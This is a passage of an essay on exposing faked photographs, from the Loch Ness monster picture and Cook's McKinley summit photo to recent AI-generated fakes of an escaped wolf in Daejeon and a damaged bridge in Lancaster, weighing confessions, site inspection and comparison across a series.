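Most people know only a cropped version of the photograph, in which the neck fills much of the frame. Boyd rediscovered the uncropped version in the late 1980s. It includes the far shore of the loch, the only part of the scene that gives a sense of scale, and the monster looks much smaller in the full picture, as Naish points out. Shuker found that *Popular Science* had printed a retouched copy in July 1934, without the bump on the head, beside a model of a killer whale whose fin it was supposed to resemble. The caption didn't mention any retouching.

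The far shore also let people restage the shot. A reader commenting on the blog Loch Ness Mystery (2017) says that Boyd, for a television documentary, lined up a model with the opposite shore and got an extremely close match. The same reader says that the American journalist Richard Smith, who doubts the confession, also came close with a four-foot model placed a bit further out. Both results are possible because a taller object further away can fill the same part of the frame. The shoreline shows which way the camera pointed but not how far away the neck was, and Wilson gave varying accounts of that distance and of where he had been standing.

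### Testing the stepbrothers' story

People do confess to hoaxes they had nothing to do with, and this photograph drew one such false confession. In 1992 a Danish magazine published a claim by Lambert Wilson, a musicologist with no known relation to the surgeon, that he had swum in the loch wearing a sea-serpent mask and that the surgeon had photographed him. He dated his swim to late summer 1934, but the *Mail* had published the picture that April.

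The stepbrothers' story passes that kind of check. Shuker, who would have been happy to disprove it, checked whether plastic wood existed in 1934 and reported that it did: the *Oxford English Dictionary* has a quotation from 1921, and the *Daily Mirror* recommended a brand of it in February 1934. According to the biographical page *About Christian Spurling*, Spurling lived in London from 1930 to 1937, between two long spells in Malaya, and later made a living as an artist. He could therefore have built the model, as could thousands of other people.

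A confession proves more if it contains something that only a participant could know. Boyd thought that Ian's did, in two places. One was the scenery, which Ian mentioned in 1975, when the familiar version of the picture showed only water and the full picture had appeared in print just once, in 1934. "Either he had a very long memory, or he took the picture," Boyd told PBS. But Ian could also have learned about the scenery from the columnist. The columnist describes the *Mail*'s original page, including the shoreline, the mountains in the distance and the wording of the caption, so he had probably looked it up, and he could easily have shown it to Ian or talked about it before Ian said anything. Police interviewers worry about this problem because a suspect's knowledge of a detail proves very little once the questioner has mentioned it.

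The other detail, the name Chambers, is better evidence. Wilson had said in 1934 that he was on his way to visit a Maurice Chambers. Ian named Chambers as his father's accomplice and never mentioned Wilson. If Ian had invented his confession from old newspapers, he would surely have started with Wilson, the famous surgeon everybody connected with the picture. Naming Wilson's obscure friend instead looks much more like a bad memory than like research. Ian could have read the name somewhere, so it isn't conclusive, but it is the best single reason to believe him.

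The physical evidence is poor, and Shuker is right to press the point. Nobody has the submarine, a photograph of it, a sketch or a receipt. Loch Ness Mystery remarks that the family could produce the hippo ashtray but nothing from the more famous hoax. Shuker also doubts that a fourteen-inch toy could carry a twelve-inch neck without toppling, or that a buoyant model would stay sunk after one push from a foot. Spurling said that a strip of lead kept it upright, and a British and a Japanese television crew each floated a replica. Shuker objects that the crews were copying a description of something nobody can examine. That's true, but they did show that such a model could float.

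Some details of the photographs don't fit the confession. Ian said that the neck "drew a proper little V in the water", but the picture shows rings around it instead of a wake. Perhaps the clockwork had run down, or he was remembering another of his five shots. Neither stepbrother explained the second photograph, in which the head has a different shape. Naish sees no reason to think that the two pictures belong together, which may well be right, but it doesn't explain how the second came to be among Wilson's exposures. The equipment doesn't match either, because Ian used a Leica, which takes a strip of film, and Wilson's pictures were on plates. Someone could have rephotographed a Leica print onto plates for Wilson to hand in, but Ian said that Chambers had sent off the film undeveloped.

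The remaining test is who gains from the confession. Shuker's alternative theory is that there never was a submarine, and that the stepbrothers made up the story to ruin the monster's reputation and avenge Marmaduke. That would be an odd way to take revenge, since Ian told one columnist and let the matter drop, and Spurling said nothing until a researcher came to his door sixteen years later. Neither man is known to have been paid, unlike the witness who swore an affidavit against the explorer Frederick Cook. Boyd's own beliefs also make the confession more credible. He believed that he had seen a twenty-foot animal in the loch in 1979, and he still believed it after exposing the picture. He told The Herald that he wanted to clear away false evidence so that people would take reported sightings more seriously, so he did have something to gain, but he was also giving up the best photograph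 his side had. Smith fairly asks why Boyd waited to publish until Spurling was dead and could no longer be questioned.

A third piece of testimony also supports a hoax but adds to the confusion about the method. In November 1970 Major Egginton, a friend of Wilson's, wrote to the author Nicholas Witchell that Wilson had admitted the picture was a fake. According to Egginton, a friend had photographed the loch and superimposed a model monster on the plate at home. That would make the picture a composite, while the stepbrothers described a staged photograph. Shuker argues that the contradiction undermines all the witnesses. It does undermine the details, but Egginton's account matches the stepbrothers' on the main point, that someone else made the picture and Wilson lent his name to it. Egginton also wrote five years before Ian's interview, and from the surgeon's side of the affair.

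The picture is almost certainly a hoax, but the confessions are less reliable about how it was done. Even Shuker says he wouldn't be surprised if it were a hoax, and Naish is confident that it is, whatever the truth about the submarine. Loch Ness Mystery, whose author believes in the monster, puts the odds of a hoax at about 60–40, mainly because two people confessed, and adds that after so many years nobody can tell a lie from a faulty memory. That seems too cautious about whether the picture was a hoax, but about right for the details. Shuker complains that sceptics accept an unsupported story about a submarine while rejecting unsupported stories about a monster. But toy submarines were on sale in Woolworths, and showing that someone used one takes less evidence than showing that a large unknown animal exists.

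### The Daejeon wolf

On 8 April 2026 a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu dug his way out of O-World, a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. Within hours a picture of a wolf trotting through a road junction near the zoo was circulating. The escape and the junction were real, but the wolf in the picture was AI-generated. The reports don't make clear whether the maker edited a photograph of the street or generated the whole scene. The city sent residents an emergency text saying that the wolf had headed for the junction. Officials used the picture in a briefing, and the news agency AFP distributed it and later withdrew it.

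Police arrested a man in his forties about two weeks later, on 23 or 24 April depending on the report. The Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun*, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that investigators compared the picture with security-camera footage from around the zoo and identified a suspect. They confirmed that he had used AI programs, checked his history of uploading the picture, and arrested him. Under questioning he admitted it and said he "did it for fun".

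The records of his AI use therefore confirmed a suspicion that police had already reached by other means. Nothing in the reports suggests that an AI company searched its logs and handed over a name. PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo*, drawing on the BBC, says that police looked at the program history on his own computer. The reports are vague about how police first identified him. Footage of an empty junction could show that no wolf had passed, but it's not obvious how it would lead to a particular man, and none of these accounts includes an explanation from police.

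How much harm the picture did is also uncertain. Police told AFP that it had delayed the capture "by as many as nine days", according to The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf*. Neukgu was free for only nine days, so this figure assumes that searchers would otherwise have caught him almost at once. Yet the same report says that he evaded capture despite several sightings. The Asia Business Daily reports only that teams searching the hills near the zoo rushed to another district, Sajung-dong, and lost crucial time. The picture very likely caused some delay, but nine days is best treated as the maximum. The police also had reasons to prefer a large number, since they had arrested the man for obstructing official duties by deception and the authorities were being criticized for believing him.

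This confession does much better than the stepbrothers' on the same tests, because it came within weeks and the man's own files supported it. His stated motive, "for fun", is the weak part. It may be true, but it is also a sensible thing to tell police when the offence carries up to five years in prison. PetaPixel notes that it isn't clear whether he sent the picture to the authorities or only posted it online, which matters for judging whether he meant to mislead the search.

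### Will there be more confessions, or fewer?

The older confessions depended on researchers being able to identify someone involved. Elsie and Frances were in their own photographs. Martin found Ian's name in a newspaper, which led him to Ian's stepbrother in the south of England. When a picture comes from an anonymous account, a researcher has nobody to visit. As of December 2025, nobody had identified the maker of a fake picture of a damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England.

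The old hoaxers also had a story worth telling. Spurling modelled a sea serpent, and Elsie drew, cut out and pinned up her fairies. Someone who generates a picture from a typed sentence and posts it with dozens of others has put almost no work into it, and may not remember it in a year, let alone forty. Institutions also don't have to explain themselves. When the White House replied about the picture of Levy Armstrong, it didn't say who had altered it or with what tool.

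However, a maker who uses a commercial AI service leaves behind far more evidence than a toy at the bottom of a loch. The service can store the account, the instruction, the time and the finished picture, and a social network can store the upload. Where police can obtain such records, a suspect has much less to gain from denial and may confess within days. But some people run image models on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. Companies also delete records, and some are in countries that won't cooperate, so a missing record proves nothing. Even when police obtain the records, somebody still has to show who was using the account.

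The bigger limit is that police need a crime to investigate. Faking a photograph usually isn't one, as Shuker says of the Loch Ness picture, and no detective would have demanded records from two girls who had faked photographs of fairies. The Daejeon man was easy to prosecute because he had sent firefighters and police officers to the wrong place. A journalist or historian looking into a fake that seems harmless can't compel anyone to talk, and still depends on someone choosing to.

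If somebody does talk, checking the story could be easier than it was for Boyd and Martin. A hoaxer who altered a real photograph may still have the camera original, perhaps with a wider view than the published version. That would be much harder to explain away than Ian's remark about the scenery. Generated elements can also be tested in a way the submarine could not, by making them again. An image model works from random noise, which depends on a number called the seed. Someone who ran the model on their own machine and kept the seed, the instruction, the settings and the exact version of the model can usually reproduce the picture almost pixel for pixel. An outsider with only the finished picture would find that very hard.

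AI also makes false confessions easier. Lambert Wilson had to invent a swimming mask, but today he could generate a dozen similar monsters and present them as rejected drafts. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could likewise claim to have made it with AI, giving anyone it embarrassed an excuse to dismiss it. Rough lookalikes should not count as evidence for such a claim. The claimant should have to produce the files used to make that particular picture, with dates that someone else recorded before it was published.

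## What can be settled by visiting the place or handling the object?

No one can examine the toy submarine used in the Loch Ness photograph, so the case that it was a hoax still rests largely on what two stepbrothers remembered. Frederick Cook's photograph of the supposed summit of Mount McKinley is older, but the rock in it still stands in Alaska, and anyone who can get there can compare it with the picture. The rock turned out to be much better evidence than the confession of Cook's only companion on the climb, who was paid for it. Cook himself never confessed.

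### Cook's summit photograph

Cook was an American doctor and a respected explorer. *The Great Polar Controversy*, by Sfraga and Stephens, recounts that in 1903 he led the first party to travel all the way around McKinley. The mountain, also called Denali, is the highest in North America at about 20,300 feet. He returned in 1906 with the Columbia University physicist Herschel Parker, the artist and climber Belmore Browne, and several others. They spent the summer struggling through rivers and swamps and gave up in mid-August. Cook then set off again with a horse packer, Edward Barrill, and on 27 September he telegraphed his backers that the two of them had reached the summit.

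Browne didn't believe it. He knew the country south of the mountain, and he reckoned Cook had not been away long enough even to reach its foot. When Browne asked Barrill about it in private, Barrill offered to tell him all about the big peaks to the south but said he should ask Cook about McKinley. That convinced Browne, but he could hardly publish it.

In May 1907 *Harper's Monthly Magazine* printed Cook's account with a photograph of Barrill holding an American flag on a snowy crest of rock. The photograph was staged, but nobody has shown that Cook altered it. The original negative seems to be lost, but an expert who examined it in 1907 would probably have found a single unaltered exposure, as Snelling did with the first Cottingley plates.

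The first useful evidence against the picture came from Cook's own book, *To the Top of the Continent* (1908). It printed a less cropped version of the photograph, which showed a second peak in the lower right-hand corner. Browne argued that anyone used to mountain photographs would see that this peak was at least as high as the supposed summit, which would be impossible if Cook had taken the picture on top of the continent's highest mountain. Horrell, in *How photographs revealed Frederick Cook's Denali hoax*, identifies the second peak as Mount Grosvenor, more than 900 metres higher than the rock Barrill stood on.

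Cook may never have seen the mistake. Ohio State University Libraries, which hold a collection of material about him, note that the book appeared after he had left for the Arctic, and he later admitted that he hadn't read it before he went. Another photograph in the book showed the little peak among its neighbours, which gave Browne and Parker some idea of its surroundings.

### Finding the rock

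The matter might have rested there if Cook hadn't announced in September 1909 that he had also been first to the North Pole. Robert Peary, who claimed the Pole for himself five days later, set out to discredit him, and Cook's McKinley claim was the easiest to attack. The Explorers Club of New York asked Cook for his diary and negatives. He asked for a month, missed the deadline and disappeared, and the club rejected his claim as "unworthy of credence".

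In the summer of 1910 Browne and Parker went to look for the rock. They had Cook's photographs and description, and a sketch map that Barrill had supplied. A photograph is a good guide for such a search because it fixes where the camera stood. If a boulder in the foreground just touches the edge of a distant peak, the camera must have been on the straight line from the peak past the boulder. Another such pair gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two cross. A searcher who compares the print with the view and sees the boulder too far to the left of the peak needs to walk left.

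Parker and Browne followed Cook's route up the Ruth Glacier. Parker was ahead when he saw the peak and shouted, "We've got it!" He climbed up and struck Barrill's pose while Browne took the picture. They estimated that the true summit was twenty miles away. They also retook several other photographs from the book and found that Cook had given them false captions. The Spectator (1914), reviewing Browne's account of the expedition, noted that a cliff Cook had described as eight thousand feet high rose only three hundred feet above the glacier.

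Cook's lie succeeded for about three years, until somebody was willing to mount an expedition. Browne later said that "no man can lie topographically", and he was right in the sense that the lie could not survive a visit. The Mazamas, a climbing club from Oregon, went to Alaska the same summer hoping to vindicate Cook, but came home convinced that he had invented the climb.

### What later visits added

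Because one snowy outcrop can look much like another, the rock had to be photographed again from exactly the same position so that the details could be compared. This was difficult because the site had changed. Dangar (1958), in *Alpine Notes*, reports that rocks had fallen from the peak and that the snow and ice had shrunk, so the surface on which Cook had stood no longer existed. In 1956 Bradford Washburn, the leading authority on the mountain, calculated that Cook's camera had been 42 to 45 feet above the present surface. A year later Adams Carter carried a fifty-foot mast to the site and sank it one foot into the ice. Another ten feet of ice had melted by then, so the camera needed to be 52 to 55 feet up, and the top of the mast was a few feet too low.

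The comparison held up. In 1996 the Boston Museum of Science commissioned a study from Litton Itek Optical Systems, a company that had analysed images of the Kennedy assassination and the Challenger disaster. Its analysts scaled four photographs of the rock, including Cook's, to the same size and overlaid them in pairs. They concluded that all four showed the same peak from nearly the same position. The museum was not a neutral client, since Washburn had directed it for decades, but the overlays are easy to check by eye, and the outlines on the right-hand side match notch for notch.

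Cook also photographed the view from the top of the little peak that he claimed was McKinley's summit, but he left the picture out of his book. Horrell describes how Washburn photographed the same view in 1998 and published the two pictures side by side. The real McKinley is visible on the horizon, 19.42 miles away and some 4,500 metres higher.

Matching of this kind gets stronger with every feature that agrees, so the result was much firmer than the size estimate for the Loch Ness neck, which depended on assumptions about the wind. Here investigators needed only to assume that no other place had rocks with the same outline.

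### What Barrill's affidavit was worth

Barrill had sworn that the picture was false before anyone found the rock. *Barrill's Mount McKinley Affidavit* (Washburn, 1989) reprints most of the statement, which he signed on 4 October 1909 and a New York newspaper published ten days later. In it he says that he and Cook climbed the little peak and went back down to where they had left their bags, and that Cook then gave him the flag, sent him up again alone and photographed him from below. He says he remarked that the eight peaks on the far side would probably show in the picture, and Cook replied that he had chosen an angle that would hide them. According to Barrill, Cook also told him to stop writing his diary on 12 September, and a few days later dictated the entries describing the climb.

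The account is detailed and agrees with what Browne and Parker found, but Barrill had received $5,000 for it. Heckathorn (2008) defends Cook in *Dr. Frederick Cook's North Pole Claim* and writes for a society devoted to Cook's memory, but he documents the payment. In Peary's papers he found the bank draft and telegrams that the lawyer who negotiated with Barrill had sent to the president of the club that backed Peary. One reads, "Have drawn five thousand covering everything." Heckathorn says that Cook and a Seattle newspaper had apparently made Barrill offers too.

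So Barrill had told two stories in writing. His diary put him on the summit, and his affidavit put him twenty miles away. By his own account he expected money from Cook in 1906 too, having been promised an extra $200 for staying with him. Nobody could have told with much confidence which document was true just by reading them. The affidavit was useful because its map could be checked against the ground, and paying Barrill could not make a correct map wrong.

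Heckathorn thinks the payments discredit the whole case against Cook. He also found Browne's financial ledger, which he says records money from Peary, although Browne wrote in his book that Parker had paid for the 1910 expedition. If so, Browne misled his readers on an important point. But Peary's money can't explain why the rock in Cook's photograph stands beside the Ruth Glacier, where Washburn and Carter photographed it again more than thirty years after Peary's death.

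Cook's defenders make a better argument when they say he may have reached the summit anyway. Perhaps the cold ruined his film and he used a picture of a minor peak as an illustration. Sfraga and Stephens reply that Cook never said so in the remaining thirty-four years of his life, and insisted that his photographs were accurate. Still, the defenders are right that the rock shows only where he took one picture. In 1994 Heckathorn led an expedition that matched a sketch in Cook's diary to a mountain that, he says, nobody can see from the place where Barrill claimed he and Cook turned back. Sfraga and Stephens think this does little to support Cook's claim, and I expect most readers to agree.

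The stronger reason to doubt the climb is that Washburn found where Cook took every photograph on the trip, and nearly all were taken in one small area about twenty miles from the summit. If Cook had gone higher, he would surely have published a picture from there.

### A damaged bridge in Lancaster

The American Alpine Club's review of *The Dishonorable Dr. Cook*, the book in which Washburn set out this evidence, suggested that the book might be the last to treat photographs and negatives as certain evidence, since anyone could now fake a photograph cheaply. The review may prove right about negatives, but Browne and Parker never relied on the negative, and their method also works on a picture altered with an AI tool.

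On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in England, causing no reported damage. Soon afterwards, a picture spread on social media that falsely showed Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its wall collapsed and rubble on the ground.

Network Rail, which runs the line, learned of the picture in the early hours of Thursday and stopped the trains while a team inspected the bridge. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, the stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services. The team found the bridge intact, and the line had fully reopened by 2 a.m. Few passengers were affected, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services*, because most trains at that hour are sleepers and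 freight, which can make up lost time. A BBC reporter also visited the bridge and confirmed it was undamaged.

The inspection showed that the picture was false but not how it was made. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's note written two weeks later, says only that people suspected AI and that nobody had verified the image's origin. This made no difference to the railway, since a painted or photoshopped collapse would have been just as false.

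On 22 December, the rail minister, Lord Hendy, answered a question in Parliament about what the government was doing about such images. According to his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its teams warn or stop trains and send staff to inspect, and meanwhile they check the report against drivers' accounts, security cameras and sensors on the structure. He didn't say which of these helped in Lancaster, and he named no new preventive measure, though the question had also asked about prevention.

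The procedure is still sensible. Stopping the trains makes sense whenever the chance that the damage is real, multiplied by the cost of an accident, exceeds the cost of the delay. Suppose that a delay costs £50,000 and a train running onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million. The railway should then stop the trains if there is more than one chance in a thousand that the picture is genuine. Even if a detector established with 99 per cent certainty that the picture was fake, there would still be one chance in a hundred that it was genuine, which is ten times too high to keep the trains running. Only somebody looking at the bridge, in person or through a trusted camera, could reduce the risk enough.

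Site checks are vulnerable because a hoaxer's few seconds of work can take up an hour and a half of the railway's time. One false alarm at midnight causes little disruption, but ten in a working day would cause a lot, and staff who had inspected nine sound bridges might be slower to reach the tenth.

AI has also weakened an inference that Browne and Parker could make safely. Because their rock matched Cook's photograph, they knew that Cook's camera had been there. The Lancaster picture also matched a real bridge, but that shows only that its maker had a photograph of the bridge to work from, perhaps one taken years earlier by somebody else. Nor do a few details that don't match still prove that a picture shows some other place, because an AI editor that redraws a whole photograph can shift a window or drop a chimney.

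### A police badge in Westbrook, Maine

In July 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of drugs it had seized. An officer had taken the picture, then used an AI tool to add the department's badge. The tool also changed the labels on the packaging and some of the objects, and nobody in the department noticed.

Members of the public did, because the lettering on the packets had turned into nonsense. This kind of damage is easiest to see in small print. If a model redraws a crease in a plastic bag slightly wrong, it still looks like a plausible crease, but a slightly wrong letter can make a word that doesn't exist.

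The police at first denied that the picture came from AI. They had some reason to think so, since a colleague had photographed real drugs and asked the software only to add a badge. But they were defending a real seizure, while the commenters were asking about the picture, which the software had altered. The denial made things worse, because a police force that insists an obviously garbled photograph is genuine invites suspicion that it invented the evidence.

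The department then withdrew the denial, published the original photograph and offered to show the seized items. The original let people see exactly what the tool had changed, but a determined sceptic might still have said that the police had generated it too. The offer dealt with that objection, since a visitor could hold the photograph beside the packets and read the labels on both. Such an offer is some evidence that the items exist even before anyone accepts it, because it would be reckless to make without them.

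Cook's photograph was unaltered but had a false caption, while the Westbrook picture was altered but had a true one. Checking the physical place or object settled both cases, though in Westbrook it established slightly less than it seems to. The department kept the items as well as the photographs, so a visit could confirm that it held drugs with those labels. Establishing where the drugs came from would require the records of who had handled them since the arrest.

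### Real objects with false papers

Handling an object reveals little when the object is genuine and the documents that come with it are false. Barrill's diary is an early example. It was a real pocket diary that Barrill had carried on the glacier and written in his own hand. Experts on handwriting, paper and ink would have judged it genuine. But if the affidavit is right, Cook dictated false entries for 12 to 18 September.

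Generative AI makes it easy to forge an ownership history for almost any object. A dealer who wants to sell a plain eighteenth-century chair as one from a famous house can ask an AI tool for a letter from the family, a receipt from a long-dead dealer and a photograph of the chair in the drawing room. A furniture expert will correctly report that the chair is old, and the buyer may take this as support for the whole story, although most of the price may depend on the link to the house, which the expert didn't test.

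A buyer who insists on seeing the original papers can examine them as objects too. The paper's age can be evidence, and under a magnifying glass, ink from a modern printer looks different from ink from a pen. A scan lacks this evidence, so a buyer who can't see the original should treat the letter as an unsupported statement by the seller. A receipt also names someone who should have a matching record. If the auction house still exists, a phone call about the lot number can reveal more than an hour spent examining the letterhead.

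The photograph of the chair gives the expert something better to work with, because an old chair collects scratches, stains and repairs and keeps them unless somebody restores it. A forger will probably give the model recent photographs of the chair to copy, so the picture may show a "1920s" chair with a crack that opened in 1990 or upholstery added last year. An examiner who has the chair can list its marks, work out which are recent and look for them in the picture, much as Itek's analysts compared notches in the rock. A careful forger could have the model remove the recent marks, but would have to know which ones they were.

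Inspection can settle some insurance claims but not others. If a claimant sends a generated picture of damage to a real vase, the insurer can ask to inspect the vase, which can settle the matter, as in the Lancaster case. If the claimant says that a thief took the vase, the insurer has only the receipt, the valuation and the old photograph to rely on. Inspection may also be too expensive for a small claim. If a customer demands a refund with generated pictures of dead crabs, the seller is unlikely to pay someone to inspect the crabs.

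### When a visit can settle the matter

These checks work equally well on a staged scene, a darkroom composite and a fully AI-generated picture, because the examiner compares the claim with the real place or object and can ignore how the image was made. This is a large advantage over software that has to recognise the traces of a particular generator, and it will last as generators improve.

Inspection can only test claims about things that last. A collapsed wall stays collapsed until someone repairs it, so an inspection an hour later can test the picture. A visit to the road junction in Daejeon would have found no wolf, but a real one could have trotted past ten minutes earlier. Visiting the scene of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest would not have shown whether she cried, either. Checking claims about passing events requires a record made at the time, such as her husband's video.

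Checking a site in person also requires access. Network Rail could inspect the bridge because it owns it and had staff nearby, but outsiders could not walk round the Iranian military sites in the alleged security-camera clips of 2025. Satellite pictures can sometimes replace a visit, since they can show a missing roof, though generally not a cracked wall. If the person who controls the site is also under suspicion, a visit is useful only to the extent that visitors can choose what to look at.

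The last condition is time, because proof can come too late. Browne and Parker published theirs more than three years after *Harper's* printed the photograph, and by then Cook had used his fame as the conqueror of McKinley to raise the money for his polar expedition. A false picture of a battle or a candidate can have its effect in an afternoon. The evidence can also change or disappear. Carter's mast fell short because the ice had melted for another year, and police forces commonly destroy seized drugs once a case is over, so the offer in Westbrook was good only for a limited time.

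## Do contradictions between several pictures still expose a fake?

When nobody can visit the place or handle the object, investigators can sometimes catch a hoaxer by comparing the hoaxer's own pictures. A single picture only has to look plausible and fit what people know about the world, but each additional picture of the same thing also has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Two pictures form one pair to compare, five form ten, and eighteen form 153. Many pairs share too little to contradict each other, but a hoaxer who keeps adding pictures has to keep track of every size, distance and count that the earlier ones established. The Cottingley girls stopped at five pictures, while Ed Walters of Gulf Breeze, Florida, took dozens, which people were still arguing about years later.

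### Ed Walters's growing series

In November 1987 the *Gulf Breeze Sentinel*, a small-town weekly, published colour Polaroids of a glowing craft with portholes. Walters, a local builder, had reported twenty encounters by the following May, according to the Pensacola News Journal (1990). The Mutual UFO Network (MUFON), which investigates sightings, backed him, and a New York publisher paid him a $200,000 advance for a book.

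Sceptics suspected double exposure, which experts had also looked for on the Cottingley plates. Posner (1992), in *The Gulf Breeze "UFOs"*, points out that Walters's old Polaroid suited this trick well because the photographer had to pull out each exposed sheet by hand. The photographer could take a shot of a lit model, leave the sheet in the camera, and then photograph the evening sky on the same sheet.

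A hoaxer who keeps adding pictures to a series can also correct faults that critics point out. In September 1988 Willy Smith, a physicist who believed in UFOs, reported that the craft was slightly lopsided. Posner says that it looked more symmetrical in later photographs. That would be strong evidence of a hoax, since a real spacecraft is unlikely to change shape in response to criticism. But Posner doesn't say which later photographs he means, and a believer could reply that they showed a different craft.

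### What the special cameras measured

A single photograph, like the one of the Loch Ness neck, can't be used to distinguish an object 2.5 feet wide at 40 feet from one 12.5 feet wide at 200 feet. A pair taken through side-by-side lenses can, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The shift is inversely proportional to distance, so at 200 feet it is a fifth of what it is at 40. Once you have worked out the distance from the shift, you can calculate the object's real size from its width in the frame.

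Investigators therefore gave Walters a Nimslo, a 3D camera with four lenses. Bruce Maccabee, an optical physicist with the US Navy and the leading defender of the photographs, compared the images from the two outer lenses. *Thread on Camera Ed Walters Used* (Hicks, 1990), a set of bulletin-board messages by someone who had discussed the case with Maccabee at length, says the lenses were too close together for accurate measurement beyond about 20 feet. Even so, Maccabee concluded that the object was between 20 and about 40 feet away, and the thread gives its width as about 2.5 feet.

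That is awkwardly small, because Maccabee's own calculations made the main craft in the series 12 to 25 feet across, according to *The Press Release*, a statement by the MUFON investigators Salisberry and Salisberry. Someone on the bulletin board remarked that in any other case people would have cried "Model!" at once. Hicks replied by asking whether he knew the "acceptable size range of ufos". It's a good debating point, and it also explains why the measurement settled so little. Two pictures contradict each other only if they show the same thing, and the smaller object could always have been a different craft.

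Hicks thought that another result favoured Walters. Maccabee had wondered aloud about a camera with lenses further apart, and Walters surprised him by building one from two Polaroids. Its pictures showed the small object again, at about the same size. Hicks asked how anyone could have positioned a model precisely enough to make the sizes match. But a model has a fixed size, so two sound measurements of it should agree without precise positioning. The agreement suggests a small, solid object, which fits a model at least as well as a spacecraft.

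Walters also chose when to use these cameras. His strongest photographic evidence came from Shoreline Park in March 1988. Several people watched him load his cameras, then left him and his wife alone for a couple of minutes. The witnesses saw flashes light up the treetops and later watched images of a UFO develop, but none saw the UFO. Hicks argued that the serial numbers on the film ruled out a swap, but the Salisberrys found that none of the witnesses had written the numbers down. By June 1990 Hicks had worked out a way to fake these pictures, and he said Maccabee agreed it would work.

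### The model in the attic

Walters moved house in December 1988. The next resident was tracing a water pipe through the attic when he found a model UFO under the insulation, and he thought little of it until a reporter asked whether Walters had left anything odd behind. Myers (1990) first reported the find on 10 June. The model was nine inches across and was made of four foam plates and a strip of drafting paper with windows punched in it. The back of the paper listed the dimensions of a house, in what looked like Walters's handwriting. The newspaper's photographers used the model to produce near-duplicates of some of his pictures.

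Walters denied knowing about it and said that debunkers, or possibly the government, must have planted it. He argued that a hoaxer would have been stupid to leave it there. When the newspaper asked whether it looked like what he had seen, he replied, "It certainly does." *Startling revelations* (Printy, 2008) reports that he later objected that it didn't resemble any of the craft in his photographs.

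The dispute centred on the model's drafting paper. Walters said that it came from plans he had drawn in September 1989 for a couple named Thomas, and that somebody must have taken it from his rubbish. If so, the model was too new to have appeared in photographs from 1987 and 1988. But the Thomas plans were for 700 Jamestown Drive and specified an exterior other than brick. The model's paper mentions brick, and its address seems to read 712. Walters had built the house at 712 early in 1987, months before his first reported UFO sighting.

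Printy, drawing on Myers's later book, adds that Myers found the city's copy of the plans for 712 with a corner torn off where the floor areas should have been. A secretary remembered Walters looking through the records a few days earlier. The match isn't perfect, because the surviving papers for 712 never show both of the model's figures at the same time. The Thomases at first thought the plans could be theirs, but later decided they weren't.

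The planting theory needs a good deal of luck. Someone would have had to hide the model where only a plumbing problem would reveal it, then rely on the finder to mention it to a reporter, since Myers said nobody had tipped him off.

A week after the story, Tommy Smith, a young friend of Walters, said that Walters had told him how he faked the pictures and had helped Smith take some himself. Maccabee rejected Smith's account on eight technical points, and Hicks concluded that Smith had photographed a real UFO and then lied by calling it a fake. Smith and Walters both passed voice stress tests even though their accounts contradicted each other, which is a good reason to ignore such tests.

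### The findings of double exposure

MUFON reopened the case and brought in Carol and Rex Salisberry, who had defended Walters in public. Their *Interim Report on the reopening of the Walters' UFO Case* (Salisberry and Salisberry, 1990) concentrated on Photo 19, in which the craft hovers over a road with a bright patch below it. The Salisberrys took most of their measurements from Maccabee's defence of the picture, which described a ring of light 7.5 feet wide and 185 feet from the camera. They assumed that the camera was 5 feet above the road.

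From 185 feet away and 5 feet up, the camera looks along the road at an angle of arctan(5/185), or about 1.5 degrees. A roughly round patch of light, 7.7 feet from front to back after allowing for the tilt of the craft, would appear 7.7 × sin 1.5° high, which is about 0.2 feet, or 2.5 inches. On the print the patch is a quarter as high as it is wide, or about 23 inches high, which is nine times too tall. The camera would have had to be 46 feet up to see it that way. Anyone can check this with a 7.5-inch paper disc on the floor, which looks like a thin line from 185 inches away and 5 inches up.

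This calculation is less conclusive than the Salisberrys thought. Paper scatters light, but Maccabee had described the road as wet, and lights reflected in a wet road appear as long streaks stretching towards the viewer. If a lamp hangs three feet above a perfectly shiny road 185 feet away, its reflection lies nearly 70 feet closer to the camera. The Salisberrys had worked out that a patch about 71 feet long would explain the picture, but they ruled it out just by looking at the print. However, a streak doesn't obviously explain the patch's diamond shape, and the photograph has other problems.

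The bonnet of Walters's truck reflects the trees in the picture but not the craft. Maccabee said the bonnet was bent, so it would not reflect lights lower than about six feet at the craft's estimated distance. According to Salisberry and Salisberry, in *Synopsis of William G. Hyzer's The Gulf Breeze Photographs*, he later doubled that estimate to 370 feet. The craft then had to be twice as big, so about 13 feet of it would have stood above the six-foot limit, and by his own explanation the bonnet should have reflected it.

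MUFON's director had asked William Hyzer, a specialist in taking measurements from photographs, for an opinion. With the Salisberrys' help, Hyzer photographed lights at many positions in front of a similar truck, and the bonnet reflected them. He concluded that Photo 19 was a multiple exposure.

His other finding made better use of the series. In all eighteen images he had copies of, the craft's dark portholes were no darker than the scene behind them. In a double exposure, the sky would show through a model's dark windows. One picture might happen to have a pale window against a dark tree, but a solid craft's dark portholes should have looked darker than the background in at least a few of the eighteen. The test is weaker for the pictures taken near full darkness, where nothing could look much darker than the sky, and Hyzer never had the original prints.

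Walters never confessed. Posner reports that Walters paid Maccabee a tenth of his book advance for a chapter endorsing the photographs. That is a reason to check Maccabee's calculations, but not to dismiss them. Maccabee accepted that a hoax was possible but said that nobody had proved one. In Hicks's *The Gulf Breeze mystery continues*, he says that a great deal of evidence would remain without anything from the Walters family. That may be true, but other people's sightings support Walters's pictures only if they saw the same thing. One couple interviewed by the Salisberrys described a craft at least 150 feet across with a single row of round portholes, while Walters's had two rows of square ones.

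The evidence points strongly to double exposures of small models. The best evidence is the house plans and the eighteen sets of portholes, neither of which depends on Tommy Smith's account.

### Six dead crabs

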